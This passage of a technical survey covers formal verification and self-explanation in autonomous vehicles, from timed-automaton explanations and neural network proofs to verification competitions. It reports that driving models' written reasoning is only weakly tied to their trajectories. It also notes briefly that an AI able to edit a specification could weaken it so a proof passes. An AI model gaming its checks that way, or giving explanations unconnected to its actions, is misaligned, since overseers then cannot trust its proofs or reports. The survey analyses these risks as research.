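Hiding a whole branch leaves the others unchanged, so it can make the model less informative but not false. Adding text is riskier because the text can be wrong. In the automaton, the car aborts because another car's priority exceeds its own by at least a constant s. The expert translates this as an emergency vehicle having the right of way, but the guard only compares numbers. If a later software update gave buses a similarly high priority, the car would stop for a bus and tell its passenger that an emergency vehicle had the right of way. The error would lie entirely in the expert's translation, since the deduction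 from the automaton would still be correct.

The same example shows why a guard is not always a satisfying reason. One condition for starting the turn is that the waiting time has run out, which Schwammberger and Klös phrase as "manoeuvre time exceeded", but a passenger who asks why the car is moving off probably wants to hear that the junction is clear.

The method assumes that the automaton covers every behaviour of the system and represents it accurately. If some behaviour is missing, the car can explain itself only in part. If the automaton is inaccurate, the explanations are probably wrong, although Schwammberger and Klös point out that engineers could use a wrong explanation to trace the fault in the model. Earlier work proved that a more elaborate version of this junction protocol is safe, but that proof does not automatically apply to the simplified version.

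### The MAB-EX loop

*Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) proposes MAB-EX (monitor, analyse, build, explain), a framework for deciding when to explain something and to whom, which an explanation model does not determine. It adapts a loop that IBM described for systems that adjust their own behaviour. MAB-EX runs alongside the system and can be added to an existing one.

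In their example, roadworks have narrowed a road, and approaching cars ask a roadside controller for permission to pass. One driver has to stop, although the roadworks are on the opposite lane and the road ahead looks free. The four steps are as follows:

1. Monitor: the program records the car's position and the controller's answer.
2. Analyse: it recognises an unexpected refusal that needs explaining. A question from the driver could also trigger this step.
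3. Build: it searches the explanation model for the reasons. Another car is already coming through, and an emergency vehicle has registered to pass.
4. Explain: it turns the reasons into text, speech or an image that suits the recipient.

The driver can then ask why a priority vehicle is registered. To answer, the program goes back through the recorded states to when the emergency vehicle registered.

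Either reason alone would have stopped the car, so a simple causal test would reject both as causes, just as it rejected Suzy's throw at the bottle. The driver should still hear both reasons, because a driver who knew only about the oncoming car would expect to move as soon as it had passed.

Blumreiter and colleagues sketch two ways of building the explanation. In the first, engineers draw trees of causes by hand, a technique one of them had already used for underwater vehicles. This method requires little change to the system but covers only events the engineers foresaw. In the second, engineers attach explanations to executable rules. A program could also run these rules forwards to answer questions such as "When will I be allowed to pass?"

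Implementation has lagged behind these designs. The 2019 paper contains sketches, and Schwammberger and Klös had not yet implemented their extraction process in 2022. In 2024, Schwammberger still described the process as only conceptual, with worked examples for a driving controller and for digital twins, which are software replicas of physical systems. Beyer and colleagues also call her work a theoretical concept in their 2026 survey.

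Schwammberger, Rakow and colleagues, in *Explain It for Safety*, extend the idea to explanations that prevent accidents. In their example, a car has to swerve towards oncoming traffic to avoid an obstacle in its lane. Its explanation model yields a formula with three conditions: the oncoming lane is relatively free, the car cannot brake in time, and the roadside is blocked. The car could put this into words for its passengers and send a machine-readable version to the oncoming car, which might then move over. The researchers propose that engineers first ask whether an ideal explanation, one that arrives instantly and that the other car can process easily, would reduce the risk enough. If it would not, the engineers need a different safety measure.

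### Reporting beliefs and goals

Some programs store the reasons for their decisions in a form that people can read. A BDI agent makes decisions using explicit beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has adopted). An engineer might give a car the plan "if the goal is to follow the route and the car believes roadworks are ahead, demand a handover". When the driver asks why, the program can look up the plan it selected and report the goal and belief that triggered it. Because the program used these to make the decision, it has less need to reconstruct the cause afterwards.

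The same structure makes the program easier to verify. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2016), Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues ran a model checker on the agent's actual code while varying the sensor input. Their case studies included a search-and-rescue robot and satellites. With this method, engineers can prove that an agent never chooses a certain action while it holds a certain belief. Dennis and other colleagues later built a prototype "Why did you do that?" button, which records the agent's decisions and uses the record to answer questions.

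The proof covers the car's decision but not whether the belief behind it is true. If the camera mistakes a parked lorry for roadworks, "I believed that there were roadworks ahead" correctly explains the car's demand, even though there are no roadworks. The approach also works only for the part of the car that engineers write as an agent. It does not work for a neural network that plans the car's path, because the network has no list of beliefs to look up.

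### Explanations prepared from traffic scenarios

*Context-aware, Ante-hoc Explanations of Driving Behaviour* (Grundt, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to explain a car's driving without needing access to the internals of its driving program. Experts prepare explanations in advance for particular traffic situations, using Traffic Sequence Charts, which are diagrams with an exact logical meaning. Each explanation consists of a situation, the manoeuvres to expect in it, and those not to expect. For example, if a car approaches a slower one and the lane to its left is free, the diagrams might show overtaking on the left as expected and on the right as not expected.

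Grundt and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, where a car overtook a slower van. They divided the manoeuvre into four situations and wrote a program to detect each one from data that arrived 20 times a second. Each program detected its situation within a millisecond, and every situation lasted more than two seconds. The explanation therefore appeared before the manoeuvre it described. They call this the first concrete implementation of the main steps of MAB-EX. The implementation assumes that experts have already supplied the explanation model, so it does not provide the missing extraction program.

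The test used ideal sensor data and no human participants, so it provides little evidence about performance on a real road or about whether passengers understand the diagrams. The design is also limited because the diagrams show what the car may do according to the explanation model, not why the driving program chose to do it. While the van is still far ahead, the diagrams show both overtaking and staying behind as expected, so the passenger does not learn which the car will do.

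The paper also shows how easily a formal specification can go wrong. Its text distinguishes between the van being more than 25 metres ahead and being closer. The printed formulas have the two inequalities reversed. This may only be a misprint, but a program built from those formulas would detect the wrong situations, and a proof that the program matched the formulas would not reveal the mistake.

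### Explaining a mismatch between two models

Another approach starts from the recipient's expectations. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) describes a general pattern in which the recipient observes something that does not follow from their own model of the system and their beliefs. An explanation is any information that, when added to those beliefs, makes the observation follow.

Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey (2026), in *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems*, built a working program on a related idea. One of their examples involves a traffic controller and two self-driving cars. The controller tells both cars to proceed and expects them to do so. The first car stops because it has detected a pedestrian. The program combines the controller's simple model of the cars with the cars' own more detailed models and a list of assumptions,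 and then proceeds as follows:

1. It checks whether the cars can do what the controller expects while all the assumptions hold. Here they cannot.
2. It finds a set of assumptions that contradict one another. The set contains the order to proceed, the expectation that the cars obey, the detection of a pedestrian, and the rule that a car stops for pedestrians.
3. It removes one of the car's own assumptions, chosen according to weights that the engineer has set, and checks again.
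4. It repeats this until the contradiction disappears, and reports the assumptions that it removed. Here it reports only the pedestrian.

Removing the rule about stopping for pedestrians would also have resolved the contradiction. Logic alone does not determine which assumption to remove, so the explanation depends partly on the weights. The procedure can also remove more assumptions than necessary. If one contradiction involves assumptions A and B and another involves B and C, removing B resolves both. But a program that removes A first may then remove B to resolve the second contradiction, and it will report both.

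The program takes much longer when it has to examine a longer sequence of steps. In the traffic example, with the length fixed at 11 steps, it took 0.07 seconds for one car and 0.60 seconds for ten. In a second example, a wind turbine did not carry out an order because the wind was too strong. The program took 0.22 seconds for a turbine model with 10 states and 7 steps, but 71.52 seconds for one with 31 states and 28 steps. Alkhiyami and colleagues consider it infeasible to compute such explanations while a system is running, and plan to compute them in advance for foreseeable problems. Their method would then have the same limitation as that of Grundt and colleagues, which can explain only situations that experts have anticipated.

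### Provably sufficient explanations of neural networks

All these methods need a model with recognisable states, rules or beliefs. A neural network instead turns input numbers into output numbers through many weighted sums and simple functions. It is still an exact mathematical object, so researchers can prove properties of it without building a separate model.

One kind of proof identifies the inputs that settle the network's answer. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) gives the standard definition. Let f(x) be the class that the network assigns to an input x with n features, such as the pixels of an image. A set S of features is a sufficient explanation if the answer stays the same whenever the features in S keep their values, whatever the others do:

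for every x′ in B: if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then f(x′) = f(x)

B is the set of inputs that the proof covers. It may contain every possible input, but often contains only those within a small distance of x. The explanation is minimal if removing any single feature from S makes it insufficient.

For example, a network with a single unit might use three yes-or-no inputs to decide whether a car should demand a handover: whether the camera detects cones, whether it reads a roadworks sign, and whether the car receives a roadworks message. The cones count for 3 points, and the sign and the message for 2 each. The car demands a handover if the total is at least 3. At the moment, all three inputs are "yes", so the total is 7.

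| Inputs held at "yes" | Lowest possible total | Is the demand certain? |
|---|---|---|
| Cones, sign and message | 7 | Yes |
| Sign and message | 4 | Yes |
| Cones | 3 | Yes |
| Sign | 2 | No |
| Message | 2 | No |

The usual algorithm starts with all the inputs and tries to release them one at a time. If it tries the cones first, it can release them, because the sign and the message still guarantee the demand. It can't then release either of the others, so its explanation is "sign and message". If it tries the sign first, it can release that and then the message, so its explanation is "cones". Both explanations meet the definition of minimal, but only "cones" has the fewest possible inputs. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) calls explanations that meet the definition subset-minimal, and those with the fewest possible inputs cardinally-minimal.

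In a real network, each attempt to release a feature requires a separate proof that no change to the released features can alter the answer. An image of 32 by 32 pixels needs up to 1,024 proofs if each pixel is a feature. Each proof can take a long time, because verifying networks made of the most common type of unit is NP-complete, meaning no known algorithm is fast in every case. Finding the smallest explanation can be harder still, since n features form 2ⁿ possible sets.

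Researchers have found several ways to reduce the work. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* replaces the network with a smaller, simplified one that gives valid explanations for the original, and adds detail only where necessary. The proofs for one image differ only in which features are fixed, so *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses what the verifier learned in earlier proofs. The paper includes an application to photographs of traffic signs.

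Another option is to choose a network that is easier to explain. In a neural additive model, a small separate network processes each input, and the model adds up the results, much as in the three-input example. In that example, releasing the cones could lower the score by up to 3 points, and releasing the sign or the message by up to 2 each. The total of 7 is 4 points above the threshold. Releasing the sign and the message, which have the smallest effects, uses up exactly those 4 points and leaves the cones as the smallest explanation. The program does not need to try every combination. However, such a model cannot represent inputs that matter only in combination, such as a sign that applies only in the rain.

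These explanations come with a strong guarantee, but only for the images in B. If B contains only images close to the original, the proof does not show what would happen if the rest of the picture looked completely different. If B contains all possible images, the network must give the same answer even for meaningless images that share the explanation's pixels, so the explanation may have to include most of the picture. The explanation is also only a set of pixels, so it may show that part of a sign's border determines the answer without showing what the network has learned about borders. The example has two minimal explanations for one decision, and the proof does not determine which one to give the driver.

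### Driving models that write out their reasoning

Some recent driving systems produce explanations in ordinary language. Vision-language-action models take in camera images and other data, write a text such as "slow down for the pedestrian", and then output a trajectory, which is a series of positions for the car to follow. The text is easy to read, but it may not match what the car does or why. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes that in some designs the text and the trajectory come from the same visual information, but the trajectory does not explicitly depend on the text. One reason for this design is that writing out long reasoning takes too long for real-time driving.

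*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song et al., 2025) tests whether a driving model's written reasoning contributes to its driving. Song and colleagues built a large set of driving questions with written reasoning and trained models with and without various kinds of information. Leaving out the reasoning made little difference to the quality of the planned routes, while leaving out the car's own motion and its navigation instructions made them much worse. They suggest that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan.

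This experiment compares differently trained models, so it cannot show whether the text matters inside any one of them. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* by altering the text written by four trained models, AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of Alpamayo. Each model then planned a trajectory from the altered text and the original images. In some tests they deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless characters. In others they reversed the stated decision, for example from stopping for a pedestrian to driving on because the road was clear, or inserted a decision from another scene.

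A model might react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. To allow for this, Manalu and colleagues also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect:

effect of meaning = change in trajectory after the edit − change after a paraphrase

If reversing the decision moved the planned path by 0.5 metres and a paraphrase moved it by 0.2 metres, the difference, 0.3 metres, would be the effect of the meaning. For comparison, they also measured how much the path changed when they blanked out the cameras. Changing the meaning of the text had only a small effect relative to this, across different models and test sets.

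This result may be harmless. If the cameras show a pedestrian and someone has changed the text to "the road is clear", a safe car should ignore the text. An explanation can be true without affecting how the car drives. In MAB-EX, for example, the explanation program only observes the system, yet its messages can name the right cause. Correctness depends on whether the text and the trajectory both respond to the same things in the world.

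A further experiment by Manalu and colleagues comes closer to testing this. When a model named an object as a reason, they erased the object from the camera images and ran the model again. If a parked lorry was the reason for moving left, erasing it should change both the text and the path. They prepared 425 such cases for three of the models, checked the edited images by hand, and discarded any that still showed a trace of the object. From both experiments, they conclude that the written reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving. The test covers only reasons that an editor can remove from a picture, so it cannot assess an explanation such as "the road is icy".

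A model can also detect a danger without acting on it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) distinguishes between whether a model contains information about a hazard and whether that information controls the trajectory. It also cites earlier findings that some planners barely react to badly corrupted images but react strongly to changes in the car's reported speed. With such a planner, the car's explanation might correctly state that a pedestrian is ahead even though the car's path depends mostly on its existing speed.

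Training may improve the match. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) trained a planner on about 100,000 driving scenarios with a reward that gave equal weight to an accurate trajectory, the right text format and faithful reasoning. A separate model called Pinocchio scored faithfulness during training, and Google's Gemini scored it in the evaluation. Using a different judge for the evaluation makes it less likely that a high score reflects only what Pinocchio rewards. But both judges are neural networks, so a high score is evidence of faithfulness but not proof.

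### What a proof can cover

Proofs can still settle some narrower questions about these models. If a design has no connection from the text to the planner, engineers can prove that changing the text never changes the trajectory. They can also define certain phrases in terms of the trajectory and have a program check each output. For example, if the planned positions at half-second intervals are 10, 9 and then 8 metres apart, the planned speed falls from 20 to 16 metres per second, which matches "slow down". *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) develops a check of this kind for use while the car is driving. However, the text often refers to the scene, as in "stop behind the lorry", while the trajectory consists only of coordinates, so the checker also needs the lorry's position.

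Such a check can catch a car that writes "slow down" while planning to accelerate, but it cannot show that the car is slowing down because of the pedestrian it mentions. To prove that, engineers would need a mathematical definition of every image that contains a pedestrian and of the same image without one. Manalu and colleagues' edited images provide a few hundred such pairs, enough to expose a model whose text is unreliable but not to prove that another model's text is always right. The models' size is another obstacle, since they have billions of parameters and verification already takes a lot of computation for much smaller networks.

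Engineers can avoid part of the problem by placing a small, verified controller between the network and the wheels. If the controller overrides the network because the car is too close to the one in front, a program can derive that reason from the controller's rules and prove it correct. If the controller allows the network's plan, the same proof shows only that the plan broke none of the rules, and the passenger still has to trust the network's explanation for the plan.

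## Proofs of timing and safety in models of autonomous systems

A verified controller that can override a neural network is useful only if it acts correctly and in time. Engineers can already prove both properties for models of cars, because deadlines and distances are numbers, and checking whether a car has kept to them requires no theory of understanding. The proofs still depend on measurements and assumptions, as the example of the car at the roadworks shows.

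### A deadline for the explanation

Suppose the car is travelling at 130 km/h and its sensors can detect roadworks from 600 metres away. If the driver never responds, the car waits 10 seconds after the demand and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, which takes about 524 metres in all. The other 76 metres last 2.1 seconds. In that time, the car has to detect the roadworks, derive its explanation, and start the chime and the text. The times in this table are illustrative:

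| Step | Longest time | How engineers establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the roadworks | 0.8 s | Measurement |
| Derive the explanation | 0.3 s | Proof, given a model of the processor |
| Start the chime and the text | 0.1 s | Proof, given the measured delay of the display |
| Driver looks up, reads and takes the wheel | 7 s | Measurement |
| **Total** | **8.2 s** | |

At constant speed, the car would reach the roadworks after 16.6 seconds, so this driver has 8.4 seconds left to steer or brake.

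To prove that the demand starts in time, an engineer can build a timed automaton with the states Detecting, Deriving, Displaying, Waiting, Manual and Stopped. One clock, x, restarts whenever the state changes. Another, y, starts when the roadworks come within range and keeps running. Each of the first three states has a time limit, such as x ≤ 0.8 in Detecting, by which the automaton must move on. The specification is:

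G((Detecting or Deriving or Displaying) → y ≤ 2.1)

A clock can take infinitely many values, so a model checker cannot try them all. It groups them into regions, which are sets of values that satisfy the same conditions in the automaton. If the engineer counts in tenths of a second, every condition compares a clock with a whole number, and there are finitely many regions to search. The longest possible preparation takes 1.2 seconds, so the automaton satisfies the specification.

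This example only requires adding three numbers, but the model checker becomes useful when steps interfere with one another. Suppose the display also shows other warnings, each for 1.5 seconds. The model checker then finds a run in which a low-fuel warning appears just as the car finishes deriving its explanation. In that run, the transition demand starts after 2.7 seconds, which is too late. The engineer can fix this by letting transition demands interrupt other messages.

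Because the chime and the text start together, time spent deriving the explanation also delays the chime. A car that looks up a prepared explanation could meet a limit of 0.3 seconds, but the program by Alkhiyami and colleagues could not, since it needed over a minute for its larger wind turbine model.

Detection time is harder to guarantee. Engineers can limit how long a neural network takes to process one image, but they cannot prove that it will recognise roadworks in heavy rain within a given number of images. If detection takes 2 seconds instead of 0.8, the car stops about 11 metres past the start of the roadworks.

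How fast a driver responds also cannot be proved and has to be measured in experiments with people. But the proof that the car stops in time does not use the driver's 7 seconds, because the car brakes by itself if nobody takes over. This is good design because it keeps the least certain number out of the proof. The proof ends when the driver takes the wheel, however, so it does not cover a driver who takes over after 9 seconds without having understood why.

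### Enforcing timing among many cars

Some of a car's timing requirements depend on what other cars do. *Enforcing Timing Properties in Motorway Traffic* (Bischopink, 2023) presents a method for making several cars satisfy such requirements together.

The method uses a logic that describes a motorway as a set of lanes. Each car has a reservation, which is the space it occupies. It may also have a claim, which is the space it would move into and works like a turn signal. A formula can state, for example, that there is free space of a certain length between cars A and B. The logic also has operators that measure the time until a formula next becomes true or since it was last true.

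Each car has its own specification, and the cars coordinate as follows:

1. Each car works out which sequences of traffic situations would satisfy its own specification up to some time limit, and sends them to a roadside unit.
2. The unit combines the sequences, taking one from each car.
3. For each combination, it checks whether the cars can carry it out within their limits on speed and acceleration.
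4. If it finds a combination that works, it tells each car when to accelerate, brake or change lanes.

The third step could go on forever, because the cars might need any number of changes in acceleration. Bischopink solves this by allowing one more change at a time until another change no longer extends the positions and speeds the cars can reach.

The main theorem has two parts. If the cars receive and complete a plan, they all satisfy their specifications up to the time limit. If they receive none, no plan exists that would satisfy every specification. Even then, the cars do not collide, provided they had not already collided, because each car's reserved space is long enough for it to stop.

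The proofs are short sketches on paper that no computer has checked, and one worked example contains a slip that a computer would have caught, though it does not refute the theorem. Two cars travel at speed 4, with a gap of 21 units between them, and the formula requires the gap to reach 15 exactly five time units later. According to the paper, the rear car cannot do this with a single change in acceleration, so it accelerates at 0.75 for four time units and then brakes at 6. By the paper's own equations, the gap then reaches 15 one time unit too early, shrinks to 14.25 and returns to 15 at time five. A single constant acceleration of 0.48 would have worked, since ½ × 0.48 × 5² = 6.

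The method may also be too slow for real traffic, because ten cars with ten sequences each give the roadside unit ten billion combinations to consider. The unit could check them in parallel, but Bischopink had not implemented the method and did not know whether it would be fast enough. The model also ignores friction and assumes that the size and braking distance of every car are known.

### How far apart cars must stay

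Braking distances come from the physics of the car. Suppose one car follows another in the same lane. The leader travels at speed u and brakes at a rate of at most B. The follower travels at speed v, takes at most r seconds to react, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The leader comes to rest after u²/2B and the follower after vr + v²/2b. The follower therefore stops behind the leader if the initial gap d satisfies:

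d > vr + v²/2b − u²/2B

For example, say both cars are travelling at 130 km/h and the follower takes 0.5 seconds to react. If the follower can always brake at 6 metres per second squared and the leader never brakes at more than 9, the gap has to be about 54 metres.

This derivation compares only the places where the cars come to rest, which is not always enough. Suppose both cars travel at 108 km/h, the leader brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and the follower reacts after one second but brakes at 8. The follower needs a shorter distance to stop, so the formula gives a negative gap, which implies that the cars need no space between them. But the follower gains 4 metres on the leader in the first two seconds, so they collide if the gap was only 3 metres. The formula is correct as long as the follower does not brake harder than the leader. A theorem prover would not accept the derivation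 until the engineer had added that condition or dealt with the other case separately.

Sarah Loos and colleagues used theorem proving to verify adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. According to *Modeling Concurrency and Reconfiguration in Vehicular Systems* (2016), they assumed known limits on braking, acceleration and response time. Acceleration matters because the following car may be speeding up when the car ahead starts to brake. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared throughout its half-second reaction time, the gap needed in the example grows from 54 to 61 metres.

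The guarantee no longer holds if any of its assumptions is false. Suppose the follower has worn tyres and can brake at only 4 metres per second squared on a wet road, while the leader can still brake at 9. The follower now needs a gap of about 109 metres. With a gap of only 54 metres, it hits the stationary leader at about 75 km/h. If the leader instead crashes into a parked lorry and stops almost at once, the follower needs 127 metres even with good brakes.

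Under assumptions cautious enough to cover nearly every case, a car would always leave 127 metres in front of it, which invites other drivers to keep cutting in and shortening the gap. The choice of limits therefore depends on physics and on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and someone has to check in operation that the limits hold.

### Collision freedom at junctions

Many cars can meet at a junction from several directions, and calculating with all their speeds at once quickly becomes unmanageable. Schwammberger's *An Abstract Model for Proving Safety of Autonomous Urban Traffic* (2018) avoids this by separating reasoning about space from reasoning about motion. It extends the lane logic to road networks of lanes and crossing segments.

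A related paper, Schwammberger's *Imperfect Knowledge in Autonomous Urban Traffic Manoeuvres* (2017), explains the idea of safety behind the model. A car's safety envelope includes its braking distance as well as its body, and the safety property is already violated if one car enters another's braking distance. An emergency stop is then still safe. For a car E, the property can be written as:

¬∃c: c ≠ E ∧ ⟨re(c) ∧ re(E)⟩

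The angle brackets mean "somewhere on the road", and re(c) is the space reserved by car c. The formula therefore means that no other car's reserved space overlaps E's.

The proof is by induction. It begins with a situation in which no reservations overlap and shows that no single step can create an overlap:

- **Claiming space** does not change any reservation.
- **Turning a claim into a reservation** could create an overlap, so the controller allows it only after checking that no other car has reserved or claimed the same space.
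- **Driving along a lane** could bring a car too close to the one ahead, so a separate controller has to keep the distance.
- **Giving up a reservation** only frees space.

Since no step leads from a safe situation to an unsafe one, every situation the cars can reach is safe. The argument works for any number of cars, whereas a model checker would have to search a larger model for each additional car.

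The abstraction leaves out much of what makes driving difficult, including vehicle dynamics and sensing. The proof takes each car's braking distance as given, so engineers need to calculate it separately, with a calculation like the one for following distance. If the reserved space is too short for a wet road, two cars can collide even though their reservations never overlapped. Cameras and radar can locate another car's body but cannot measure its braking distance. In the 2017 paper, each car therefore knows only its own braking distance, and the cars need to communicate. The proof also requires every car to follow the protocol, which a human driver or a cyclist would not do.

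Collision freedom alone also permits a junction where no car ever moves. If two cars claim the same segment at the same moment, both may withdraw and try again indefinitely. *Introducing Liveness into Multi-lane Spatial Logic lane change controllers using UPPAAL* (2018), also by Schwammberger, addresses this problem for lane changes with UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata. Bischopink and Schwammberger later studied fair controllers for intersections, where fairness means that no car has to wait forever while others keep going ahead of it. The priority numbers in the junction example serve this purpose by rising the longer a car waits.

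### Controllers that learn from data

All these proofs are about rules that people wrote. Farrell and colleagues describe the choice between written rules and learned components as a trade-off, because rules are usually easier to inspect and verify, while learned components work better on larger problems.

Engineers often use reachability analysis to prove properties of a learned controller. It follows a whole set of possible situations through time instead of just one. Suppose a network sets a car's braking rate to (60 − gap)/10. If the gap is between 40 and 50 metres, the braking rate is between 1 and 2 metres per second squared. From these ranges and the equations of motion, a program calculates all the possible gaps a tenth of a second later. It then feeds them back into the network and repeats the calculation. If none of the sets contains an unsafe gap, the controller is safe for every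 starting gap from 40 to 50 metres over the period the calculation covers.

The calculated sets are usually larger than the true ones. A program that stores only the two ranges must allow for a gap of 40 metres combined with a braking rate of 1, although the network would brake at 2 in that situation. The larger sets keep the proof valid, but the excess can grow at every step until the set contains a collision that could never happen. Tools limit this growth by tracking how the quantities depend on one another and by splitting the starting set into smaller pieces.

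Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest results of an annual competition for such closed-loop proofs, in which the controller and the machine influence each other. Four tools attempted 12 problems. None of the controllers had more than 1,000 neurons, the units of a network, or more than five hidden layers. The results included the following:

- **Following another car:** The network has five layers of 20 neurons. The leader suddenly slows down, and the follower has to keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of driving. All four tools proved that it does so for 5 seconds, and none needed more than 3.2 seconds of computing time.
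- **Avoiding another aircraft:** Nine networks of 100 neurons each advise a pilot whether to climb or descend. Two tools proved that the aircraft stays clear if it starts by descending at 19.5 feet per second, even when the pilot makes the worst permitted choice at each step. With faster descents, they found violations.
- **Steering a simplified car to a target:** Three tools proved that a network with 500 neurons succeeds.
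- **Docking a spacecraft:** The network has two layers of 256 neurons, and its speed limit depends on its distance from the other craft. In simulations it appears to work, but no tool could prove this for the full range of starting velocities. One tool proved it for a range half as wide. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of the speed limit.

The way engineers train a controller can make it much easier to verify. One tool took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller for an obstacle-avoiding robot, but 2.3 seconds to verify one whose training included uncertainty about the robot's position.

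A verification result can depend heavily on how the system is modelled. Three tools modelled a pendulum controller as updating its output every 0.05 seconds and proved that it meets its specification. A fourth modelled it as updating continuously and found a violation. Both results can be right because they concern different models, so an engineer has to know which model matches the physical controller.

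Networks can be far larger if the proof concerns only a network's response to a single input, without any feedback from a moving machine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on 24 main sets of problems. The year before, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, had counted eight teams and 16 main sets. The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182. Some of its results were:

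| Network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in a network does not by itself determine how hard the network is to verify. Some problems for the largest network varied only one pixel, which leaves few images to consider. The traffic sign networks are much smaller, but in at least 36 cases a small change to the image altered the answer, so no proof was possible. When researchers first posed the aircraft network problems, some took days and others never finished. Three tools have now settled all of them with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

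Even with these proofs, a network that gives the right advice in every situation the specification covers can still steer an aircraft into danger over a sequence of steps. The closed-loop competition tests for this kind of failure.

Verifiers can also be wrong. In a set of 50 cruise-control problems, one tool proved 34 and two others each refuted 17, a total of 51, so at least one problem received both answers. Rounding is a likely cause, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but a computer that runs a network rounds them. The organisers accept counterexamples that miss the specification by up to 0.0001, but they don't treat an opposing proof as wrong. Other errors are more serious. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want to require every tool to output a proof that a separate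 program can check.

### The falling cost of proofs

The tool in second place, Vibecheck, took its developers two months to create with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. AI is also starting to write parts of the proofs.

Proofs about software used to take a great deal of effort. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. The proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself, according to *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), an article about Dafny, a programming language designed to reduce that effort.

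In the programming language Dafny, a solver does much of the proving automatically. When it fails, the programmer often has to guide it with annotations, such as a statement of what stays true each time a loop repeats. Most software developers have never come across the logic these annotations require. The Dafny article therefore proposes dafny-annotator, a tool that uses language models and search strategies to add them automatically.

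An AI that makes mistakes can still produce reliable proofs. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so the AI has to try again. People then need to trust only the checker, a small program that is itself verified. This is a stronger safeguard than most neural network verifiers offer, because their users usually have to trust the whole tool.

A proof checker does not check whether the specification is the right one. An AI could have produced a valid proof of the first specification for the roadworks controller, which a car could satisfy by explaining only one handover per journey. A proof that the display software never crashes does not show that the text appears on time or is true. If an AI can edit the specification as well as the proof, someone must also check that it does not weaken the specification to complete the proof.

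Making proofs easier to produce will probably help most with a car's software, where engineers need to verify the program itself, and less with how the car behaves on the road. An AI can prove the formula for the following distance in moments, but engineers still have to find out how much grip worn tyres have on a wet surface. Easier proofs also let a team verify its software again after every update, instead of relying on a proof about an older version.

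### Comparing the properties

Timing, collision freedom and energy use are properties of single runs, and engineers can measure most of the quantities involved. For energy, an engineer can extend a timed automaton with a running total, such as the charge left in a drone's battery, and require that enough always remains for the flight home. The proof then depends on the rate of consumption, which changes with the wind and the battery's age.

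Privacy and explainability, as hyperproperties, need models that are harder to build, since leaving out one possible run can change what an observer knows.

The examples in the last column are of different kinds, so their sizes are not directly comparable. The proofs for any number of cars were done by hand on very abstract models, while computers checked the auction, the coin game and the neural networks.

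| Property | Model needed | Logic or method | Main assumptions | Largest example proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Timed automaton | Temporal logic with clocks | Every step keeps to its time limit | Motorway traffic with any finite number of cars (Bischopink) |
| Collision freedom | Map of reserved space, or equations of motion with a controller | Spatial logic, theorem proving or reachability analysis | Braking and reaction limits hold; every car follows the protocol | Urban traffic with any number of cars (Schwammberger); nine 100-neuron networks advising a pilot (Sasaki and colleagues) |
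| Privacy | All runs, with what each observer sees | Temporal logic with knowledge | Observers receive no signals outside the model | Auction with five bidders (Finkbeiner and colleagues) |
| Fairness | Timed automata for competing cars | Temporal logic with liveness | Cars report their waiting times honestly | Controllers for an intersection (Bischopink and Schwammberger) |
| Energy use | Timed automaton with a running total | Temporal logic with costs | Rates of consumption are known | None in the work discussed here |
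| Explainability | All runs, with what each agent sees and can change | Temporal logic with knowledge and causes | The recipient knows the model and reasons perfectly; the definition of cause is suitable | Coin game with 12 players and 4,096 transitions (Finkbeiner and colleagues) |

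## Run-time monitors, hardware trials and accident investigations

On a real road, the assumptions behind a proof can fail at any moment, and the proof gives no warning when they do.

### Whether a proof can reach a physical machine

In *Program Verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) distinguishes algorithms from programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove theorems about it. A program, on his account, is a causal model of that structure. What a program does when it runs depends on a processor, a memory and a power supply, and no one can prove by logic alone how those will behave. He concludes that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing what programs do is "not even a theoretical possibility".

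The article angered many computer scientists. A group of them dismissed it as unserious in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, to the same journal, and said that program verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee.

Both sides are partly right. By a theorem of geometry, a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 metres has a right angle. A builder who lays out a corner with string relies on this theorem, although it concerns ideal lines. If the corner is not square, the builder checks whether the string has stretched rather than doubting the theorem. Similarly, a proof about a car shows that it stops in time if certain conditions hold. Fetzer is right that no proof can establish that they hold, but engineers can measure many of them, and a program can keep checking them while the car drives.

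### Building a monitor from a specification

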